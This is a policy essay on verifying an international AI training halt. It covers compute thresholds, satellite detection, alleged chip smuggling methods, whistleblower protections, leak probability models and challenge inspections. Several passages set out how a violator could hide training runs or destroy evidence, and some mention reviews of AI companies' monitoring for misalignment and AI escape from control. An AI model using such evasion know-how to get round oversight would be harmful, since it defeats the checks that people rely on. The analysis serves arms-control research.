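Published treaty proposals set limits at both ends of this range. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring above 10²². They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that three others specify a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future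 Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, set it at 10²⁷. The table shows how long a run at each limit would take.

| Proposal | Ban above | With 1,000 H100s | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

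Satellites would help a lot in enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the smallest site they could detect would need eight years to reach it, and reaching it sooner would require a much larger site. They would help less with lower limits, since that same small site could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and 10²⁴ in about three days. Training the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take 10,000 H100s about four months.

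These times could easily be shorter. Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that training uses half of a chip's maximum 8-bit speed. At that rate, an H100 would do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days. Chips are also becoming more efficient, which matters because satellite searches rely on heat. If the next generation does twice as much computing per watt, a 10 MW site will hold twice as many H100-equivalents and give off the same heat.

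A higher limit would be easier to monitor but would allow more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms and data keep letting developers do more with the same amount of computing. They note that some models close to the frontier in 2025 had used only slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention that year, used about 4 × 10²⁴. By the same arithmetic, 5,000 H100s could repeat that run in a little over three weeks at a site of about 5 MW.

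The largest training runs have usually been easier to notice than smaller ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, found that the computing used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because companies built larger supercomputers. Companies favour one huge site because it finishes a run sooner, and they normally have no reason to hide it. A halt would give violators a reason to accept a slower run on a smaller site.

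They could also spread the run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. This is less efficient, because the chips have to exchange results over long distances, but the methods are improving. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month if they lost no time to communication, or in two months if they lost half. Investigators might photograph all ten sites without recognising what any of them was for.

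For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to its six main layers of verification.

Some proposals also limit how much computing equipment anyone may have in one place, which would simplify an investigator's job. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Finding a larger unmonitored cluster would then be enough to establish a breach, as finding a chemical weapon is, without proof of what the cluster had computed. But 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and use only about as much electricity as a dozen American homes. *A Narrow Path* bans clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or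 about 5,000 H100s at their maximum 8-bit speed, but a cluster of that size is still below the detection floor. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, and satellites would probably reveal a site that exceeded it, unless the operator had made some effort to hide it.

### What a known data centre is doing

Most AI data centres would probably remain legal under a halt. Scher and colleagues, for instance, want people to keep access to existing AI services. Running a finished model to answer questions, known as inference, uses the same chips and cooling towers as training and produces heat in the same way. A satellite image can show that a site is large and busy, but not whether its chips are being used for inference or to train a forbidden model.

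Outsiders can know a lot about a site's hardware without being sure who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's Omaha site has 237 MW of computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and lists four types of Google chip that it probably uses, but gives the user only as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". At other sites, AI companies rent computing from firms such as Amazon and Oracle under contracts that are often secret. Investigators have a similar problem when they try to identify a spyware vendor's customer from its servers.

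If all that equipment worked on one model, it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours. A careful operator could spread the run over a month, using about half a per cent of the site's capacity, and any change in the cooling or the electricity bill would be too small to notice. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need the whole site for only about five months, and the site would look the same during that time as it does now.

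Outsiders would learn little from internet traffic. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters over the data centre's internal network. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the external traffic, such as downloads of training data, as modest and intermittent. The operator could bring the data in on disks and disconnect the training network from the internet.

Detailed power readings might reveal more, since training and inference can use electricity in different patterns. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work this way if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it. Outsiders also wouldn't have these readings, because the meters are inside the building. Inspectors with access to the chips could do considerably better.

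Outside observers could check a halt much more easily if it required whole sites to shut down. Epoch AI already uses thermal images and video from drones to judge when a new data centre begins operating, and the same methods could show that a supposedly closed one was still warm. They would be most useful for very large sites that had no permitted work to do. But few governments are likely to agree to switch off services that their own citizens and companies use, so most sites would probably stay warm from permitted work.

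### What smuggling cases have revealed about chips

A secret data centre needs chips, and only a few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces nearly all of the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they use. In principle, watching these companies should be easier than searching the world's buildings. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the resulting prosecutions show how buyers have got round such controls.

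The largest of the cases involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. A copy of the announcement published by MCAC, a Maryland state agency, mentions false documents and dummy servers staged to mislead inspectors. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported that surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to take the labels off real servers and put them on the dummies. Anyone who then checked only the labels would have thought the real servers were there.

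Press accounts differ on how much went to China. Fox News reported that the defendants diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers. The BBC story *Trio charged over alleged plot to smuggle Nvidia chips* gives the same sum as the value of the equipment that an unnamed company bought, some of which may not have been diverted. The Justice Department gave a clearer figure for April to mid-May 2025, saying that servers worth more than half a billion dollars were diverted in those weeks.

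That amount would be enough for a serious breach of most proposed limits. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, so $510 million would buy roughly 20 MW of equipment. That is about twice the detection floor if the equipment is all in one building, but splitting it equally among three would put each building below the floor. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the servers could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. Prosecutors announced the charges about ten months after the shipments.

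Other cases describe similar methods on a smaller scale:

- The BBC story also covers ALX Solutions, whose two operators allegedly told Super Micro that their chips were for a customer in Singapore. Between 2022 and 2025, they are said to have sent goods to shipping firms in Malaysia and Singapore and then on to Hong Kong and mainland China.
- In a separate case from March 2026, three people allegedly tried to buy chips worth millions of dollars from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026).
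- In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure".
- In October 2026, the FBI's investigation of Greg Lui, who owned a technology company near Los Angeles, led to charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries.

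The Taiwanese case is small compared with the others, but the number of servers makes it easy to estimate how much training they could do. If each server was the usual eight-chip model, the group handled 1,040 B300 chips. Each chip does the work of more than two H100s, so together they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks.

These are mostly allegations that no court has yet tested. They also cover only alleged smugglers who got caught, so they can't show what share of illegal shipments investigators discover. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) found repeated use of companies that appeared legitimate and transit points in Southeast Asia. Most smugglers may work this way, or it may only be the method that American investigators have learned to recognise.

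In these cases, journalists mainly reported what prosecutors had found. The useful evidence, such as the surveillance video, came from people who could demand records and make arrests. Civil-society investigators would have had public records, including company registrations and perhaps customs entries, but the alleged smugglers had falsified those.

A diverted shipment would also be only a lead, because chips that reach China in breach of American law may be used to run an ordinary chatbot rather than to train a model. But if investigators learned during a halt that 5,000 chips had vanished on the way to Malaysia, they would at least know to look for a data centre and roughly how large it was.

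### What a released model reveals

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can try to calculate its training FLOP as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and count them. Outsiders normally have to take the developer's word for the number of tokens.

DeepSeek reported, for example, that DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it made R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those figures imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, in line with the 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give for R1, which had additional training. If DeepSeek had actually used three times as many tokens, the total would have been close to 10²⁵ FLOP, but the downloaded file would have been the same size and outsiders would have had no direct way to detect the difference.

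With a closed model, which customers can use only through the company's own service, both numbers may be secret, so analysts have to guess them from the model's speed, price and test results. Scher and colleagues charted the training of notable recent models but could include confident estimates for only some of them.

Test results are a poor guide to the size of a training run. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what succeeded. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. An outsider who inferred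 from o3's results that OpenAI had carried out a much larger pretraining run would have been wrong.

Outsiders also can't tell from a model which chips trained it. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that Huawei chips had done some of the training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "some of the training" could mean the expensive pretraining stage or only the cheaper work that follows. Huawei didn't specify which. Although the model had been public for months, researchers trying to settle the question turned to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors.

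A released model can still sometimes be good evidence of a breach. If a developer published a model with two trillion parameters, all used for every token, its training would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP after less than a trillion tokens, which is very little data for a model of that size. A violator who understood this would presumably not publish such a model.

### What companies choose to publish

In November 2026, outsiders learned from OpenAI itself how quickly its pretraining had been improving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist released measurements of the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026).

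The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the 13 models in the release. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out a model that OpenAI uses only internally. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. With only a dozen or so points, the exact ratio is uncertain, but the acceleration is clear.

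METR couldn't have done the calculation without OpenAI's figures. Pachocki wrote that the company had hesitated to publish the figures because they help competitors see where it stands. Raschka (2026) called the release "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data. He published Anthropic's own curve in reply on 4 December, about ten months after the acceleration at OpenAI began.

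Outsiders had some information. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains the jump. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. An OpenAI executive had publicly described the March model in similar terms, but an observer could not have worked out a sevenfold acceleration from such remarks. gw's explanation is plausible, though the published losses alone don't show whether it is right.

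The figures also come from OpenAI itself, which measured the losses on code from its internal systems. Nobody else has that code, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether the list of models is complete. That may not matter much while companies publish voluntarily and have no rule to break, but under a halt, a violator could leave the forbidden model off the chart.

Pachocki has suggested that developers set common limits based on loss, with each promising not to cross them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Outsiders would find such a limit even harder to check than a limit on FLOP. They can estimate FLOP from buildings and chips, but to measure loss they would need access to the model as it was after pretraining, and companies normally release a later version. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers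 to get more out of reinforcement learning.

### Models that nobody outside can test

A halt could also forbid models with certain capabilities, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Investigators would then need to test the model, and counting chips would help them only indirectly.

Anyone can test a released model, but the results for a closed one may be misleading. The company may have trained it to refuse hacking requests, so a poor result could reflect either those refusals or a lack of ability. With an open-weight model, researchers can remove most refusals through further training and then test what the model can do.

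None of this applies to a model that stays inside the company. Outsiders know about the internal model on OpenAI's chart only because OpenAI chose to include it. Developers already have commercial reasons to use a model themselves before or instead of selling it, and a halt would add a strong legal reason. A government that wanted a hacking model for its own intelligence service would have no reason to release it.

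The forbidden ability might not require a large run. A developer could take a model that was legal to train and make it much better at hacking through reinforcement learning. Scher and colleagues try to address this with a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on training that modifies an existing model. But 100 H100s could do that much training in a month and would fit in the shipping container that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

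Hacking is unusual among dangerous abilities because using it creates victims. If an operator used the model to attack a hospital or a ministry, the victim's computers would contain logs and perhaps malicious code, which investigators could examine much as Citizen Lab examines a phone. They might establish that somebody had broken in and how. It would be harder to show that an AI system had done it, rather than a skilled team, and harder still to trace that system to a particular developer. The training would also have finished before the attack began, so if a developer had trained the model but not yet used it, investigators would have no victim's computers to examine.

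## What insiders, leaks and inspectors could add under an AI halt

A secret training run might have no victims, but the people who buy the chips, wire the building, write the code and approve the budget would all be witnesses, and any of them could tell an outsider. One engineer with a copy of the training log could settle whether the run took place, which satellite images can't do.

### Who would know about a secret run

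Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employee likely to know about different breaches of an AI agreement. What each of them could prove varies a good deal:

| Witness | Could probably show | Probably couldn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher or engineer | The code, the logs and the size of the run | Where hidden chips came from |
| Data-centre operator | How many chips were busy, and for how long | What the chips were computing |
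| Builder or maintenance worker | The address, the cooling and photographs of the servers | Whether the servers train models or only run them |
| Chip supplier or shipping agent | Serial numbers, dates and a destination | What happened after delivery |
| Utility employee | A large, steady demand for electricity | That the building contains AI chips at all |
| Official, lawyer or accountant | Who ordered the run, and that they knew it was forbidden | Technical details |

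How much proof an investigator needs depends on the rule. Showing that a training run passed 10²⁴ FLOP requires the engineer's logs or something close to them. But under the ban on unmonitored clusters that Scher and colleagues propose, an electrician's photograph of a room full of AI servers would provide most of the proof.

A violator could avoid most of these witnesses by using an existing data centre. Nobody would have to build anything or smuggle chips, and the electricity bill need not change noticeably. Only the engineers, the people who allocate computing time and whoever gave the order would need to know. Outsiders are also least able to detect this kind of breach.

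The number of engineers can be fairly small. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper. These lists leave out many people who could report a breach, such as maintenance staff and the Microsoft employees who ran the computers for GPT-4. The lists also include many people whose work a violator could skip. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous computing budget to develop a frontier model.

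AI systems may further reduce the number of people involved by doing more of the engineering. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concluded that Anthropic's July 2026 models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk. Some people would still be needed to give orders and keep the building running. Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but the people who removed it would also be witnesses.

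### How a witness could report safely

An engineer in a secret government project can't assume it's safe to report the project by email, because the government may have tampered with the engineer's computer or put a camera behind the desk. Tools such as Tor, which hides who is talking to whom on the internet, don't protect against either.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employers regularly send relevant staff to meet the verifier, the body that checks compliance, in person at a nearby office that it guards. All of them would go and stay for the same length of time, so a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. Large companies such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has about 100,000 employees, could send only those most likely to know something. An employer might send impostors or leave people out, so the verifier would check visitors against published research and test whether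 they knew what their jobs required.

A second difficulty is that an engineer can take part in a breach without realising it. A manager might tell engineers that a training run is well below the limit while telling the verifier something different. Under the same proposal, engineers could read what their employer had declared about their work, on a computer whose screen neither the employer nor the verifier could see. The verifier would take a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to check that the employer had not shown its staff a different version.

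The proposal also limits what a witness may hand over. An engineer could describe the breach and say where to look, but could not give the verifier the model, its code or its training data. The employer could later ask staff what the verifier had asked them, to check that nobody was seeking trade secrets. Safety is another reason for such limits. The Hacking Team leak put working attack code online along with the invoices, and somebody who published everything from a forbidden AI project might release the model itself.

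Scher and Thiergart would add guarantees of asylum, and interviews in neutral places with people who work on AI. They rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible and think governments could set them up in less than a year, whereas many technical methods need years of research. Scher and colleagues include similar ideas in a draft treaty, which would protect employees, suppliers, contractors, officials and their relatives. It would also cancel any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a report, and treat retaliation as a separate breach.

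Their draft is weaker on interviews. American and Chinese officials would question researchers, but the researcher's own government could oversee the conversation "to ensure no misconduct". Few people would admit to working on a secret state project in front of an official from that state. The neutral location in the earlier proposal is clearly better for this purpose.

Paying informants might help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their tips, and Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at $600 million. An AI agreement might produce no fines to share, so governments would have to fund the rewards. Scher and colleagues worry that a government would see such payments as bribes to its citizens to betray their country.

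### What the law protects now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

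These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A data-centre electrician would have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who tell a public agency about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident. A report about an oversized training run that had not yet hurt anyone might not be protected unless the halt was also written into American law.

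The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader. It protects contractors, former employees and suppliers' staff. Scher and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The extension has applied since August 2026. The Directive protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act.

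Neither law would help much if the government itself violated the halt. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems built solely for military or national security purposes, and the directive doesn't change the rules on classified information. An American who gave an international inspector classified details of a secret project could face prosecution. After the contractor Edward Snowden exposed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance in 2013, US prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since.

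Nuclear agreements have the same gap. As Scher and colleagues note, nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects informants from retaliation by their government. Asylum is the most useful promise other countries can make, because it doesn't depend on the violator's courts. But informants have to leave the country first, preferably with their families, and a government can take away the passports of engineers it suspects.

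### How long a secret might last

The best known attempt to calculate how quickly insiders give a secret away comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that huge scientific frauds, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse. He assumed that each of *N* insiders has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in a year, deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then:

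L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

Grimes estimated *p* by working backwards from three American scandals. For each, he assumed the chance of exposure had reached one in two by the time the secret came out. The National Security Agency's internet surveillance, with 30,000 staff over six years, gives a yearly chance of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ per person, or about one in 244,000. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis, gives nearly the same figure. The FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, with 500 insiders over six years, gives 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 4,100.

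These rates give the following chances that a secret AI project would leak. The number of people in the first row is close to the number of authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper.

| Insiders | One month, lowest rate | One month, highest rate | Two years, lowest rate | Two years, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 2% | 0.8% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 7% | 8% | 84% |

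With 1,000 insiders and two years, the model puts the chance of exposure anywhere from very low to about one in three, so we can conclude very little from it.

The paper's original formula was also wrong for secrets whose keepers die or leave over time. It implied that the chance that a secret had already been exposed could fall as the years passed, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. One reader asked in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) whether much of substance was left without the faulty material. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equations that March. Results for a constant number of insiders, including those in the table, did not change.

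A smaller flaw remained in the formula, which treats the chance that somebody leaks during a year as the expected number of leaks that year. That number can therefore never exceed one, and the chance of exposure within a year can't pass 63 per cent, however many people know. When Grimes (2021) switched to weekly figures in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, 2.1 million telecoms employees reached even odds of exposure in five weeks. With yearly figures, they would take about 36 weeks. The difference hardly matters for small groups. But for 10,000 insiders at the highest rate, letting the expected number of leaks grow with the number of people raises the chance of exposure within two years from 84 to 99 per cent, and within one month from 7 to 18 per cent.

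The estimates of *p* are a bigger worry than the algebra, because all three secrets they are based on came out. If a hundred similar secrets are still being kept, the true leak rate is much lower, and nobody can count them. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks his other choices outweigh it, because he deliberately overstated how many people knew. The figure of 30,000, for example, is the agency's entire staff. If only 300 of them understood the surveillance programme, the rate per person would be 100 times higher. Both objections are sound, and since the first would lower *p* and the second would raise it, *p* could be well outside his range in either direction.

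A secret AI project would also differ from these cases in other ways. The leakers were Americans with access to a free press, whereas a violator could choose a few hundred loyal people and watch them closely. But some AI researchers believe the technology could kill everyone, which is a stronger reason to speak up than most employees ever have. Another assumption in the model is that a leak always works. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failures, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors over about five years, and they ignored them. Internal complaints can be ignored for years unless somebody outside the organisation also receives them.

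The main problem with relying on spontaneous leaks to enforce a halt is that they would usually reveal a forbidden model only after it existed. A site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, but even at the highest of the three rates, the chance of a leak from 1,000 insiders would take about three years to reach 50%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because people would know about the project while it was being planned and might talk long after it ended. A late leak could still expose the violator and lead to the model's destruction, if nobody had copied it.

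Interviews could shorten the wait because inspectors don't have to rely on someone coming forward. Suppose they privately interview 50 people who know about a secret run, and each has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, whether on purpose or by contradicting a colleague. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the violator has chosen and coached them so well that each has only a 0.2 per cent chance, it falls to about 10 per cent. Nobody has measured these chances for AI researchers, and the first decent evidence would come from the first interviews under a real agreement.

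### What insiders and reviewers revealed in 2026

No halt was in force in 2026, but two departures from leading AI companies that year give some idea of what insiders say when they speak out. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

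These resignations drew a lot of public attention to AI risk. In press and newsletter accounts, however, they were warnings about how companies behave, not proof that anyone had broken a particular rule. To act on a report, inspectors would need something like a place, a date or the name of a project. Under a halt, a resignation would be a good reason to offer the person a private interview, and Scher and colleagues propose keeping track of where former AI researchers work.

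Outside reviewers with access to company documents produced more specific evidence. In October, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

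Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. For the November review of automated research, METR had much fuller access to non-public data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings. That is a sensible compromise for a treaty to copy, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

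A company that gives outside evaluators access can also withdraw it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies (which it discloses), and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for being unhelpful.

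Under a halt, that authority would have to come from governments. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China supply auditors to work inside selected high-risk organisations. A company couldn't remove them, although its government might. They would also have a clearer job than METR had. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor with the logs can, however, tell whether a company has exceeded a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even if that limit is a crude proxy for danger.

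### How a public allegation becomes an official finding

The best known exposure of a hidden facility by an outside group came in August 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran's government was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The Natanz site was a uranium enrichment plant. The group wanted to overthrow the government, so nobody could simply take its word. Some observers also suspected that a foreign intelligence service had supplied the information.

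The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was able to check, and its director saw the plant at Natanz in February 2003. Building it was not clearly a breach, because the terms Iran had then accepted required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But the visit led to wider inspections, environmental samples and difficult questions. By November 2003 the agency had established that Iran had imported and processed uranium without declaring it, which did break the rules. The agency's board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005.

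Inspectors with legal rights found the violations after the exiles had found a building. Scher and colleagues note that member states also helped, by giving the agency satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared enrichment. Still, the visit came six months after the announcement, and the formal finding took three years. Those delays were tolerable for a plant that needed years to produce enough material for a bomb, but a violator could complete several training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP before inspectors arrived.

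The Landmine Monitor is a precedent for checking compliance without inspectors. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires governments to report on their stockpiles and clearance work, but it created no inspectorate. Since 1999 a coalition of campaign groups has published the Monitor, whose researchers compare those reports with evidence from the field. Member governments then have to answer awkward findings at the treaty's meetings. In 2013, for example, after journalists and campaigners had reported new minefields, Yemen acknowledged that a violation had taken place on its territory in 2011.

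A similar "halt monitor" could track the public part of an AI agreement by recording which governments had passed the necessary laws, declared their data centres and admitted inspectors on time. That would already be more than the Pall Mall signatories have for spyware. The monitor would be much worse at finding secret training runs, because they would probably leave less evidence for outsiders to find. Mines stay in the ground and injure people who can describe what happened, and spyware leaves infected phones and victims who can come forward.

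### How a tip could lead to an inspection

An inspectorate could confirm a report from an engineer or an NGO through a challenge inspection. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a member may request one based on "credible information" about dangerous AI activity. If the executive council approves, the country has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

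The approval rule is a serious weakness. The council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft also lets the inspected country help choose the inspectors. It is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A similar rule would suit an AI halt better, provided the United States and China would agree to it. Even that rule would not guarantee inspections, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

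The draft doesn't define "credible". The standard ought to be fairly low, because an unnecessary inspection causes only a few days of disruption and some risk to trade secrets. Suppose inspectors think there is a 2 per cent chance that a country has a hidden cluster. Suppose also that there would be a detailed tip 30 per cent of the time if the cluster existed, and a false one 1 per cent of the time if it didn't. A tip then raises the chance to about 38 per cent. If investigators also learn of a missing chip shipment, and such news is five times as likely when there is a hidden cluster as when there isn't, the chance rises to about 75 per cent.

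Either figure would justify an inspection, but not punishment. The same draft allows "protective actions" against a suspected violator, ranging from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes. They are a last resort, normally used only after sanctions or other pressure. The draft requires "credible evidence" for them, which sounds hardly stricter than its standard for inspections. A treaty that permits both should set a much higher standard for force and normally require an inspection first.

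Rivals would have reason to plant false reports, either to get a look inside a competitor's data centre or to embarrass its government. A violator might send false reports about its own innocent sites to use up the year's 20 inspections and make inspectors distrust the next informant. If planted reports raised the rate of false tips in the example from 1 to 10 per cent, a tip would raise the chance of a hidden cluster only from 2 to about 6 per cent. Forgery is also easy now that anyone can have an AI system write a convincing set of emails and invoices.

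The best defence against false reports is to ask informants for details that somebody else can check. Scher and colleagues would require governments to register the serial numbers and locations of chips in large clusters. If an informant photographed a server whose number was registered in another city, inspectors could go there and check whether the registered machine was present. They would have to examine the machine and not just its label, because smugglers have allegedly moved labels from real servers to dummies. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that the verifier had confirmed independently. The verifier could also penalise deliberate fabrication while protecting informants who made honest mistakes.

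Inspectors could also ask the government for an explanation first. Under the draft, it would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer. That is reasonable if the problem might be a clerical error in the chip register, but it would be a mistake if inspectors suspect a secret run, because 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, before the answer is due.

Even 24 hours' notice is enough to destroy some of the evidence. The 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take up about 500 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so an operator could copy it to a pocket-sized drive and wipe the servers before inspectors arrived. Moving the servers would be much harder. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 of the usual eight-chip machines, which weigh around 130 kilograms each, so the operator would have to move more than 150 tonnes of equipment out of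 a building that other countries are watching. At an undeclared site, the chips would therefore probably be enough to prove a breach of the ban on unmonitored clusters, even if every file were gone. At a declared data centre, the chips are supposed to be there, so inspectors would need surviving logs or a witness.

A government can also refuse to let inspectors in. In 1993, acting partly on intelligence from member states, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites to investigate undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency never got its inspection, but it reported North Korea to the UN Security Council because of the refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make such a refusal a violation in itself.
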